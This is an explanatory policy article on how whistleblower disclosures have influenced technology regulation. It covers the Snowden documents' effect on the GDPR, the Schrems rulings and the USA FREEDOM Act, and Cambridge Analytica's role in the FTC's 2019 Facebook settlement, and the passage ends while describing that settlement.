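# How whistleblower disclosures have shaped technology regulation and the oversight of AI developers

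## What counts as a whistleblower disclosure, and how one can lead to a rule

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports conduct they believe is illegal or dangerous, either to someone able to act on it or to the public. A disclosure is the information they pass on, whether documents, testimony or a public statement. The technology industry has seen many disclosures since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists classified documents about electronic surveillance. Insiders have since released internal files from Facebook (now Meta), and researchers have left AI companies and publicly warned about the systems they helped to build. Some of these disclosures were followed by new laws, fines, lawsuits or voluntary promises, and others by very little. Whistleblowers' influence on regulation is hard to measure because a rule that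 followed a disclosure may already have been on its way.

Researchers most often use the definition of whistleblowing in Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985): present or former members of an organisation reveal illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people or bodies that might do something about them. A person can therefore be a whistleblower without alleging a crime. Legal definitions are narrower. *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reports that each agency defines "whistleblower" to suit its own work.

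### Four kinds of disclosure

Most insiders first report a problem inside the company, to a manager or a compliance hotline. *Internal Reporting*, Ethical Systems' summary of research on business ethics, says that the great majority of cases are reported this way, and that outside reports tend to follow when an organisation punishes or discourages internal ones. An internal report can fix a problem quietly, but it cannot lead to a public rule while nobody outside the company knows about it. It does leave a record of what managers knew, which investigators may find later.

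A report to a regulator goes to an office with legal powers, usually in confidence, so the public may never learn of it. Officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told GAO that insiders save them time by pointing to the useful documents and explaining how a company's practices work.

Documents given to the press let outsiders check an accusation against the company's own words. They are usually the strongest public evidence, but the whistleblower chooses what to copy and journalists choose what to print, so the company can say the selection is misleading.

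A public warning made without supporting documents, for example in a resignation letter or an interview, depends on the speaker's position and credibility. Many warnings about AI are of this kind, partly because they concern what a future system might do, which no internal file could settle.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, treats the last two kinds as one category, "public disclosure". Keeping them separate helps when judging evidence. One person may also make several kinds of disclosure. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal company documents in 2021, went to the press, the SEC and Congress.

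### The steps from disclosure to rule

A disclosure that ends in a rule usually leads first to press coverage, then to legislative hearings, then to an investigation by a body that can demand documents. The result is a law, a penalty, a settlement or a voluntary promise by the company. Some disclosures skip steps, since a confidential tip can go straight to investigators and a company can make a promise in response to bad publicity alone.

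Many potential disclosures are never heard. Specialists told GAO that courts will probably not enforce very broad non-disclosure agreements, but that employees often do not know this and stay silent. Other disclosures are overlooked among the many claims agencies receive. The SEC received more than 14,000 tips from two people in the 2024 fiscal year, and the IRS reported that it spends significant resources answering purely speculative claims.

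Press coverage of a disclosure fails if it fades before an official takes up the matter. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress*, guidance from a support office of the House of Representatives, warns that congressional offices need not work with whistleblowers and have "far more work than bandwidth". The Signals Network's *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), a guide from a group that supports whistleblowers, suggests approaching a member who leads on the issue or on whistleblowing, or who represents the insider's district, and notes that Haugen worked with offices that had already focused on technology oversight. This advice is sensible, but following it makes it harder to tell whether a disclosure caused what followed, because the politicians who respond most strongly are often those who already had plans of their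 own.

A hearing produces testimony and attention but imposes no binding requirements. An investigation can do more, because investigators can demand evidence beyond the documents the whistleblower chose. It fails when the conduct breaks no law that the agency enforces. The company may also learn of the investigation early. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told GAO that some agreements require employees to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement, which gives the company time to prepare its answers and shape testimony.

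The last step has a different weak point for each outcome:

- A new law needs a majority, and often the consent of someone who can veto it.
- A penalty needs an existing law that the company broke, and evidence that would survive in court.
- A settlement needs a company that prefers paying to fighting, and may leave the disputed facts undecided.
- A voluntary promise needs only pressure, and the company can drop it once the pressure has gone.

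### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have studied why governments act on some problems and ignore others that look just as serious. The best-known account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, summarises it as three largely independent streams. The first is made up of problems that officials recognise as theirs to solve. The second is made up of worked-out proposals, which analysts and campaigners may have had ready for years. The third is politics, made up of elections, interest groups and the public mood. Change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a political opportunity come together, which Kingdon called a policy window.

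Windows are short. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts abruptly to another problem before anyone can draft options from scratch, so a proposal generally has to exist before the attention arrives, and most windows close with nothing done. A disclosure mainly adds to the stream of problems and seldom includes draft legislation.

A problem can also reach the agenda without leading to a rule. Signé describes later work that separates an "agenda window", in which a problem meets a proposal, from a "decision window", in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether the proposal passes. The accused company takes part in both. Khanal and colleagues, whose 2025 work Signé also reviews, call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because these companies promote some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying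 and research.

Kingdon also coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm affects or could affect an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention an event will draw.

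Leaked documents on a front page can meet every part of this definition, but a confidential report to a regulator cannot, since the public does not hear of it. Warnings about advanced AI fit less well, because although they do concern future harm, if everyone is at risk there is no particular community to organise around it. A leak also differs from an oil spill in that the harm may have gone on for years before it suddenly becomes known.

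In research on disasters, DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often as experience with a problem accumulates. In one of their examples, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings, another of their examples, get a great deal of attention in the United States but seldom lead to new law, because the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

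### Four tests of cause

People who work with whistleblowers often credit them with a great deal of influence. In January 2024, the chief executives of five social media companies testified to the US Senate about harm to children. *Big Tech Accountability Depends on Better Protection for Whistleblowers* (The Signals Network, 2024) suggests that the hearing "may never have happened" without insiders. That may be right, but the fact that disclosures came before the hearing does not show that they led to it. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence.

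1. Was the proposal already under way? If lawmakers were about to pass it, the disclosure probably added little. An existing draft does not settle the matter, though, because on Kingdon's account successful proposals nearly always exist beforehand. What counts is whether the draft was moving or stuck. Proposals on oil spills had been stuck before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

2. Did its text change afterwards? The most persuasive finding is a new clause that deals with the very thing the documents revealed and that no earlier draft contained. A general tightening is weaker evidence, since bills change for many reasons. DeLeo and colleagues add a caution that applies here: a law passed after an event does not prove that lawmakers learned from it, and many such laws simply send more money to existing programmes.

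3. Did officials cite the disclosure? A reference in a court complaint or an official explanation of a bill carries more weight than one in a speech, because politicians have reason to attach a famous name to something they already wanted. Silence can mislead too. To protect its sources, the SEC does not say publicly which penalties began with a whistleblower, so a confidential report may have caused a penalty without leaving any visible trace.

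4. What happened where the same disclosure met different institutions? If a government with a draft in hand acted and one without a draft did not, the disclosure was not sufficient by itself. If a government that paid it little attention adopted the same rule anyway, it may not have been necessary. Signé, drawing on Birkland, gives reasons to expect such differences: the effect of an event depends on existing public interest, on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups stand ready to use it. The comparison is imperfect because governments copy one another.

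For a fine or settlement, the questions are whether the regulator had opened an investigation before the disclosure and whether it added accusations afterwards. A disclosure can also change the date or strength of a rule that would have come in some form anyway, which is still an effect, though a smaller one than creating the rule.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower law affects which disclosures reach officials. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish someone for making it. Such punishment, called retaliation, includes dismissal, demotion, lawsuits and lost pay.

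The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Protection depends on the industry, the kind of wrongdoing and who receives the report. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* notes that technology employees have no statute of their own and must rely on others where those happen to apply. Deadlines for retaliation claims range from 30 days to three years, depending on the law.

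Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron. According to its text on govinfo, the law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud or a breach of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor, but it does not list journalists. It applies to companies with publicly traded shares, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended it to employees of their private contractors, according to the National Law Review. Employees have 180 days to complain about retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and can win back their job and lost pay. To be protected, a technology worker worried about a dangerous product generally has to present the concern as one about misleading investors.

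Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis, the SEC pays a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The Act also lets employees who suffer retaliation sue for double back pay, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) describes a ruling that limited this protection to people who had reported to the SEC. Someone who lost their job after telling only a manager has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley. SEC rules also forbid companies to obstruct contact with the agency, including through non-disclosure agreements. The largest penalty for doing so was $18 million, according to GAO.

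The FTC, by contrast, cannot pay informants or protect them from retaliation, and GAO found that OSHA cannot take up their complaints either. This gap matters for the technology industry because the FTC handles many of its privacy and consumer cases.

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), all 50 states have some law against retaliation, but most, unlike New York, protect only reports of lawbreaking. The federal statute that protects warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not anyone broke a law, covers government employees. A private employee who warns of something lawful but dangerous is therefore largely unprotected. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) describes two measures that address this gap for some AI workers: California's SB 53 and a proposed federal act.

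The European Union's 2019 directive is broader than any one of these American laws. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it. Companies with 50 or more workers must set up a reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months of the acknowledgement. Workers may instead go directly to a public authority. If they later suffer harm at work, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Workers cannot waive these rights by contract.

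The directive protects people who go public only under certain conditions. They must have first reported to an authority, directly or after an internal report, and seen no appropriate action in time. Otherwise, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably fail to deal with it, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation. The directive does not change the rules on classified information, so it does not protect someone who leaks secret surveillance files.

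Member states had until December 2021 to carry out most of the directive. All 27 have now passed laws to do so, but none fully complies, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). According to Whistleblowing International Network's *New Report Finds EU’s Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven*, some states deny protection to people who did not report inside their organisation first, although the directive makes that step optional.

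## The Snowden documents and European data protection law

In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing classified documents that Edward Snowden had copied from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One early story concerned PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained emails, chats, stored files and other material from American internet companies. Common Dreams' *NSA Taps in to Systems of Google, Facebook, Apple and others* (2013), a reprint of the *Guardian*'s report, cites a top secret document that claimed "direct access" to the companies' systems. The report names nine services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. US prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act the same month, and he has lived in Russia since.

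The story implied that the firms had let an intelligence agency take their customers' data at will, which they denied. In *What the ...?*, Google's chief executive and chief legal officer, Page and Drummond (2013), wrote that the company gave no government direct access to its servers and had not heard of PRISM until the day before. Phillip, Martinez and Stern (2013), in *Internet Companies Deny Offering Government Access to Customer Data*, reported a similar response from James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who complained of "numerous inaccuracies" and said that the collection targeted only non-Americans abroad. However, GBH (2013) summarised *New York Times* reporting that seven of the firms had negotiated with the government over supplying user data.

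The Snowden documents were strong evidence that a secret programme, PRISM, existed and that well-known companies supplied it with data, but they were unreliable on how the data left the companies' servers. PRISM rested on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government gives a company a "selector", such as an email address, and the company must hand over the matching communications. Brand (2016), a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, told the Senate that the board had rejected the description of this as "bulk" collection.

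The NSA ran PRISM, and the companies were obeying orders they could not discuss in public, but much of the damage still fell on them. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, recounts that their image suffered again when newspapers reported that the NSA had reimbursed some of them for complying. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called some of the US government's statements "profoundly unhelpful". The legal consequences came later and were larger. European legislators and judges had no power over the NSA, but they could regulate any company that handled Europeans' data.

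### The General Data Protection Regulation

The European Commission had proposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in January 2012, seventeen months before the leak, to replace a 1995 directive. The proposal required companies to get explicit consent before collecting personal data and limited what they could do with it afterwards. It also strengthened national regulators, who would be able to fine a company up to 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

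Rossi describes the lobbying that followed. A former German member of the European Parliament led Facebook's team in Brussels. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU hinted that investment might go elsewhere, and US officials argued that the law would slow trade and make crime harder to fight. By May 2013 the Parliament's civil liberties committee had received more than 3,000 amendments and postponed its vote. Jan Philipp Albrecht, the Green member in charge of the bill, said that companies had written more than 80 per cent of the amendments suggested from outside. He feared that Parliament would weaken the existing law. On 6 June, just before the PRISM stories appeared, Viviane Reding, the commissioner sponsoring the stricter law, said that the new rules must not fall below the level of protection in the 1995 directive, which she called her "absolute red line".

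The leak changed the debate quickly. Rossi found that coverage of internet privacy tripled in leading newspapers in the five largest member states. In July Reding called PRISM "a wake-up call" and the reform "Europe's answer". Albrecht said that the companies had won over members of the centre-right European People's Party, but these members now asked for a clause against NSA surveillance. On 21 October 2013 the committee approved a stricter text with one vote against. Albrecht said everybody was surprised that members had accepted his strengthening amendments in two hours. The full Parliament backed the text in March 2014 with 621 votes.

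The committee also restored a clause that dealt with the conduct PRISM had exposed. A Commission draft that leaked in late 2011 would have required a company to get a European regulator's approval before giving personal data to a foreign court or agency. After lobbying from Washington, the Commission dropped the clause before publishing its proposal. The committee's version also required the company to tell the person concerned. Negotiations with the member states then weakened the clause. Under Article 48 of the final regulation, a foreign order to hand over data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article doesn't require a regulator's approval, and companies can still rely on other legal grounds for a transfer.

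### Whether the regulation would have passed anyway

Rossi's explanation draws on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", in which business has most influence over issues that voters ignore. Members of Parliament relied on companies for expertise while few people followed the bill, but had a reason to listen to others once the public was paying attention. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, make a related argument about foreign firms. When an issue is prominent, EU institutions worry about their legitimacy, and campaigners can turn a foreign company's money and connections against it. *Transnational Policy-Making, Issue Salience, and the Development of Privacy Regulation*, a conference paper with the same argument, uses leaked business position papers to examine five main parts of the law. It attributes the rise in public attention to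 Snowden and concludes that American firms have the least influence when attention is high.

Other researchers give the EU's own institutions more credit. *Explaining the Emergence of European Data Protection Norms* attributes the growth of these rules mainly to EU bodies that pushed for them, often against the wishes of member states, and treats Snowden as an external shock to a process already under way. Atikcan studied which groups lobbied on each side and found that business was split. Finance and retail firms opposed the regulation, but a large and varied group of other firms outmatched them. If so, business posed less of a threat to the bill than Albrecht feared. *The four year battle for the protection of your data* (2018), by the campaign group EDRi, credits both Albrecht's team and the Snowden documents.

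Rossi's evidence also has limits. His search terms caught any article on internet privacy, so part of the tripling is coverage of the surveillance story rather than the bill. His account of the danger before June 2013 relies on Albrecht and Reding, who had reason to sound alarmed. His account ends with the Parliament's vote in March 2014, but the law also needed the agreement of the member states, which did not settle their position until June 2015. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, and it took effect in 2018.

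Judged by the four tests of cause set out earlier, the leak very likely made the Parliament's version of the GDPR stricter and won it a larger majority, though its effect on the final text is less certain. Europe would probably have passed some version of the law without Snowden. The proposal was already under way before the leak, but it was losing ground. The text changed afterwards. Parliament's higher fines, of up to 5 per cent of turnover, are weak evidence of Snowden's influence because they were a general tightening. The restored clause is better evidence because it addressed what the documents had revealed, although somebody in the Commission had thought of it first. Officials constantly cited PRISM, but doing so served their interests. An objection from the bill's opponents is stronger evidence. John Higgins, who ran the trade association DigitalEurope, complained that Reding was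 "confusing matters" by linking the scandal to her bill, and lobbyists are unlikely to have objected to the link unless it was harming their case.

### Max Schrems and the two annulled agreements

The documents had a more direct effect in court. The EU has generally prohibited the export of personal data to countries with weaker protection since 1995, as noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains. In 2000 the Commission decided that American companies could receive the data if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student who later founded noyb, used Facebook, which ran its European business from Ireland. In June 2013 he complained to the Irish data protection regulator.

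Schrems argued that Facebook's Irish company sent his data to the United States, and that the PRISM documents showed the NSA could obtain data from Facebook there. He concluded that American law did not protect his data adequately, whatever Facebook had promised under Safe Harbour. The regulator refused to investigate, on the grounds that the Commission's decision of 2000 was binding and that he could not prove that the NSA had looked at his own data.

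Schrems took the regulator to the Irish High Court. In 2014 the judge accepted that Snowden's revelations demonstrated "significant over-reach" by the NSA, and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the regulator had to follow the Commission's Safe Harbour decision. In October 2015 the court answered that national regulators must examine such complaints, and went further by annulling the decision. It held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that Europeans had no legal remedy in the United States. The court relied for its facts on the Irish court's findings and on two papers the Commission had written in response to the leak.

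American officials objected that PRISM was a targeted programme, and the oversight board's findings support them on that point. But Safe Harbour would still have failed if the phrase "direct access" had been corrected. US national security law overrode its principles whenever the two conflicted, and Europeans had no legal remedy, however their data left a server.

The Commission and the US government replaced Safe Harbour with the Privacy Shield in 2016. Schrems had revised his complaint because Facebook was also relying on standard contracts that the Commission had approved for exporting data. The regulator brought that question to the Irish High Court, which heard experts on American law and referred the case to the Court of Justice again. In July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield. It found that surveillance under Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary,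 and that the official appointed to handle Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies. The court upheld the standard contracts, but companies now had to check whether foreign law would override their protections. By then the case depended much less on leaked slides, because the US government had officially described PRISM and the oversight board had published a long report on it.

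Companies bore the consequences, and thousands of them twice lost the legal basis for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing these transfers under standard contracts.

Of all the European outcomes, the 2015 Schrems ruling is the easiest to trace to the Snowden documents. Both the complaint and the first referral cite Snowden by name, and nobody had brought such a challenge in the five years between Section 702's enactment and the disclosures. A challenge might eventually have succeeded without them. The text of Section 702 had been public since 2008, and the European Parliament received a warning in a 2012 study that the law exposed Europeans' data in American cloud services. The Court of Justice was also growing stricter on surveillance, and in 2014 it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies store customers'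 records.

### The successor agreement in 2026

A third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 2023. In response to the 2020 ruling, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. noyb calls the agreement largely a copy of the earlier ones and points out that the court is part of the Justice Department and was created by an order that any president can change.

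Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the agreement and lost in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). A privacy specialist told Euronews (2025) that the Court of Justice had struck down both earlier agreements.

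A second threat to the agreement concerns the FTC's independence and has little to do with surveillance. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the FTC at will. The EU had accepted the agreement partly because the FTC, which enforces companies' promises under it, was independent. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), writing as chair of the board of European data protection authorities, asked the Commission to assess the matter closely. noyb wants the Commission to withdraw the agreement. Propp and Swire (2026) reply that the ruling does not undo the arrangements for complaints about surveillance.

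In *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, Duball (2026) reported on 19 November that EU and US officials expected the litigation to have no practical effect. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework, Latombe's appeal was still pending, and Schrems was drafting a new challenge.

### The American response

The first Snowden story, published on 5 June 2013, revealed a secret court order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act that required Verizon to give the NSA records of all its customers' calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the phone records programme and PRISM separately (PCLOB, 2014). In January 2014 it concluded that the phone programme lacked a proper legal basis and should end. Six months later it largely accepted Section 702, the law under which PRISM operates.

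Congress also limited government surveillance without limiting the data that companies could collect for themselves. The USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 banned the bulk collection of phone records but left PRISM in place. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to request those connected with a specific term, such as a phone number. The Act also provided for independent lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases, and it let companies publish more about the orders they received, as they had asked.

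The case for a Snowden effect is stronger here than for the GDPR. Congress extended Section 215 in 2011 without ending bulk collection, but after the leak it banned the practice that the Verizon order had revealed. It helped that Section 215 was due to lapse on 1 June 2015, and that a federal appeals court ruled that May that the programme went beyond the law. But that ruling also stemmed from the leak, because the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, was a Verizon customer and could use the published order to show that the NSA had its records. Months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had spied on them.

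The same documents thus led to limits on companies in Europe and on the government in the United States. The institutions that received the leak can explain the difference. Europe had a privacy bill in its Parliament and a court able to annul data agreements, but neither institution could give orders to the NSA. Congress could, and it had a surveillance law about to expire but no comparable privacy bill close to passing. The Obama administration had outlined a consumer privacy law in February 2012, a month after the Commission's proposal, and published a draft in 2015, but Congress never passed it. The leak strengthened measures that already had a route to adoption but did not create a route for those that lacked one.

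PRISM itself has grown. The US government counted 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013 and, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), 349,823 in 2025. The authority lapsed on 12 June 2026 because of a failed attempt to tie its renewal to a voting bill, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026). Companies must still hand over data because the surveillance court approved another year of collection in March.

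## Cambridge Analytica and the penalties on Facebook

In March 2018 the *Observer*, the *New York Times* and Channel 4 News reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, the consultancy's director of research until late 2014. The United States had no general privacy law, but since 2012 an FTC order had forbidden Facebook to mislead users about their privacy. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order.

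The coverage conflated two claims. Documents supported the claim that Cambridge Analytica had taken and misused Facebook data, and regulators later confirmed it. The story became famous for the claim that psychological targeting with this data had swung the US election and the Brexit referendum, but the evidence for that was much weaker.

### How the quiz app collected the data

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected the data in 2014 with an app called thisisyourdigitallife. His company, Global Science Research, recruited Americans, some through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to fill in a personality survey. The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested*, published in March 2017, reported that these workers had to install the app before they could collect their payment of $1 or $2.

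The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described how the app collected data in a closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). The app copied each user's Facebook data, including the pages they had "liked", and also took data from the user's friends unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. About 300,000 people used the app. Facebook estimated that it collected data on up to 87 million people, or nearly 300 for each user.

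The survey gave Kogan personality scores for the people who took it. By comparing those scores with their Facebook likes, he could estimate the personalities of friends who had not taken it. In June 2014 he agreed to sell the results to SCL Elections, part of the British group behind Cambridge Analytica. The two companies matched about 30 million American voters by name, date of birth and location to files that SCL already held, and scored them on traits such as party leaning and how often they voted.

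Facebook's rules at the time allowed apps to collect friends' data. WGBH's *What did Cambridge Analytica do during the 2016 election* (2018) explains that Kogan could gather it for academic purposes but could not pass it to a third party. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would cut off access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. In May Kogan asked to keep his access for longer. Facebook refused, saying the request would breach its terms, but let the app keep running for the rest of the year.

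### What Wylie added

Much of this was already public. In December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data from Kogan's survey to help Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign. Leswing (2015) summarised the story the same day in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, noting that most of the people affected had never given permission. The reaction was mild, and Mother Jones' *Don't Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook's Sins* (2015) called psychological profiling of Facebook users "practically old hat". Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not warn users. No American agency was investigating when The Intercept reported in 2017 that the survey had yielded 30 million usable profiles. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company's investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing".

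Wylie brought documents and was willing to be named. The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), a reprint of the *New York Times* report, cites a company email confirming that Kogan had supplied more than 50 million raw profiles, and financial records showing that the company had spent over $800,000 collecting them. Cambridge Analytica had certified to Facebook that it had destroyed the data, but the reporters saw some of it. Facebook now called the affair "a scam – and a fraud" and suspended Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie.

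Wylie had taken part in what he exposed. He had found Kogan, and he admitted that his team "weren't really asking" where the data came from. Cambridge Analytica said he had left to start a rival firm and wanted to hurt his former employer. His motives matter little for the emails and financial records, which others could check, but more for his wider accusations. In *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Wylie (2018) alleged that the firm had used hacked material and offered to discourage people from voting, and that it might have exposed its data to Russian intelligence. He had not worked on some of these projects. The ICO gave the National Crime Agency reports of possible Russian access, and found no additional evidence on the company's servers of Russian involvement.

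According to his Senate statement, Wylie had also reported the matter to British authorities months before the newspapers published the story. The Information Commissioner did not announce that she was looking into the Facebook data until the weekend the story appeared.

Political circumstances probably explain why the 2018 reports had much more effect than the 2015 reports. By then Trump was president and Facebook was under attack for spreading Russian propaganda. Morris (2018), in *Cambridge Analytica Wasn’t Quite What It Claimed to Be*, observed that the public had taken little notice of a decade of warnings about data gathering until the technology appeared to disrupt politics. Feinstein (2018), in *Prepared Statement by Senator Dianne Feinstein of California*, listed six countries that had opened formal investigations of Cambridge Analytica by mid-May. The company had already announced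 that it was closing.

### Whether the targeting swung elections

Wylie said Cambridge Analytica was meant to be an "arsenal of weapons" for a culture war, and that it looked for people's emotional vulnerabilities and exploited them. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had made similar claims to potential clients, though he told a parliamentary committee that Kogan's work had been "fruitless". Both men had reasons to exaggerate the firm's powers, and Nix had reason to play down the Facebook data once politicians asked about it.

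The ICO's investigators had better evidence than either man's word. They examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and tried to reconstruct how the firm had processed its data. They found that it relied mainly on well-known methods and freely available software. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people in their training data, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff doubted the results and worried about what their managers were telling the public. The firm also appeared to have exaggerated when it advertised "5,000 data points" on each of 230 million Americans.

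The commissioner concluded that the Brexit referendum campaigns could not have used Kogan's data, because the data he sold covered American voters. Cambridge Analytica did limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU, but it involved membership records from the UK Independence Party. Byline Times (2020) complained that newspapers had treated a letter of limited scope as clearing the Leave campaigns in general. That is a fair criticism of the coverage, but it does not weaken the finding about Kogan's data.

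The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 US election, but could not establish which data they had used or where. It did not try to assess whether any advertisement had changed a vote.

Academic research makes a large effect unlikely. Facebook likes reveal a good deal about people. The Intercept cites a 2013 study by three of Kogan's former colleagues in which likes predicted race with 95 per cent accuracy and party with 85 per cent. Persuading people is harder than predicting their traits. The best-known evidence that personality targeting works is a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, which reported that advertisements matched to personality brought up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or general ones. Those advertisements were for products such as cosmetics and phone games. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw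 each version, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The effects of political persuasion are weaker still. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeted policy messages in survey experiments. Targeting sometimes produced a clear advantage, but using more than one personal characteristic added nothing, which counts against the idea that detailed psychological profiles make messages much more persuasive. These studies don't rule out a small effect in 2016, when fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the presidency, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

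### Why the FTC could impose a penalty

The FTC's main power over privacy comes from a law against unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) explains that the FTC can seek civil penalties in court from a company that violates an existing order against it, and gives Facebook as an example.

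Facebook's order came from a 2011 case in which the FTC accused the company of deceiving users in several ways. The FTC alleged, for example, that Facebook told users outside apps could see only the information the apps needed, when they could reach nearly everything. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It barred the company from misrepresenting the privacy of users' information and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme.

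According to FTC (2019), Facebook then repeated much the same conduct. Four months after the order became final, it removed a notice from its main privacy page explaining that friends' apps could receive a user's information. The sharing continued, even for people who chose the strictest settings on that page, unless they also found a separate page for apps. The FTC also alleged that Facebook often enforced its rules on developers according to how much money it made from them. To prove these charges, the agency would have had to compare what Facebook told users with what it did. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, said that allegations about elections fell outside the case and remained unresolved.

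The FTC also brought cases against Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan for deceiving Facebook users, but it had no earlier orders against them. Nix and Kogan accepted restrictions on their future business but paid no penalty, unlike Facebook, which had let them collect the users' data.

Wylie's disclosure very likely caused the FTC case. The order had been in place since 2012 and the main facts had been in print since 2015, but the agency opened its investigation only after the March 2018 reports. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that had helped to obtain the order, told the Senate that the FTC could have prevented the episode by enforcing it. The complaint also went beyond Wylie's documents, accusing Facebook of misleading users about facial recognition and of taking phone numbers that people had supplied for security and using them for advertising.

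### The dispute over the settlement

The 2019 settlement, which lasts 20 years, required Facebook to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and to review the privacy risks of every new product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, with possible criminal penalties for a false statement. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the three Republican commissioners voted for the settlement and the two Democrats voted against it.

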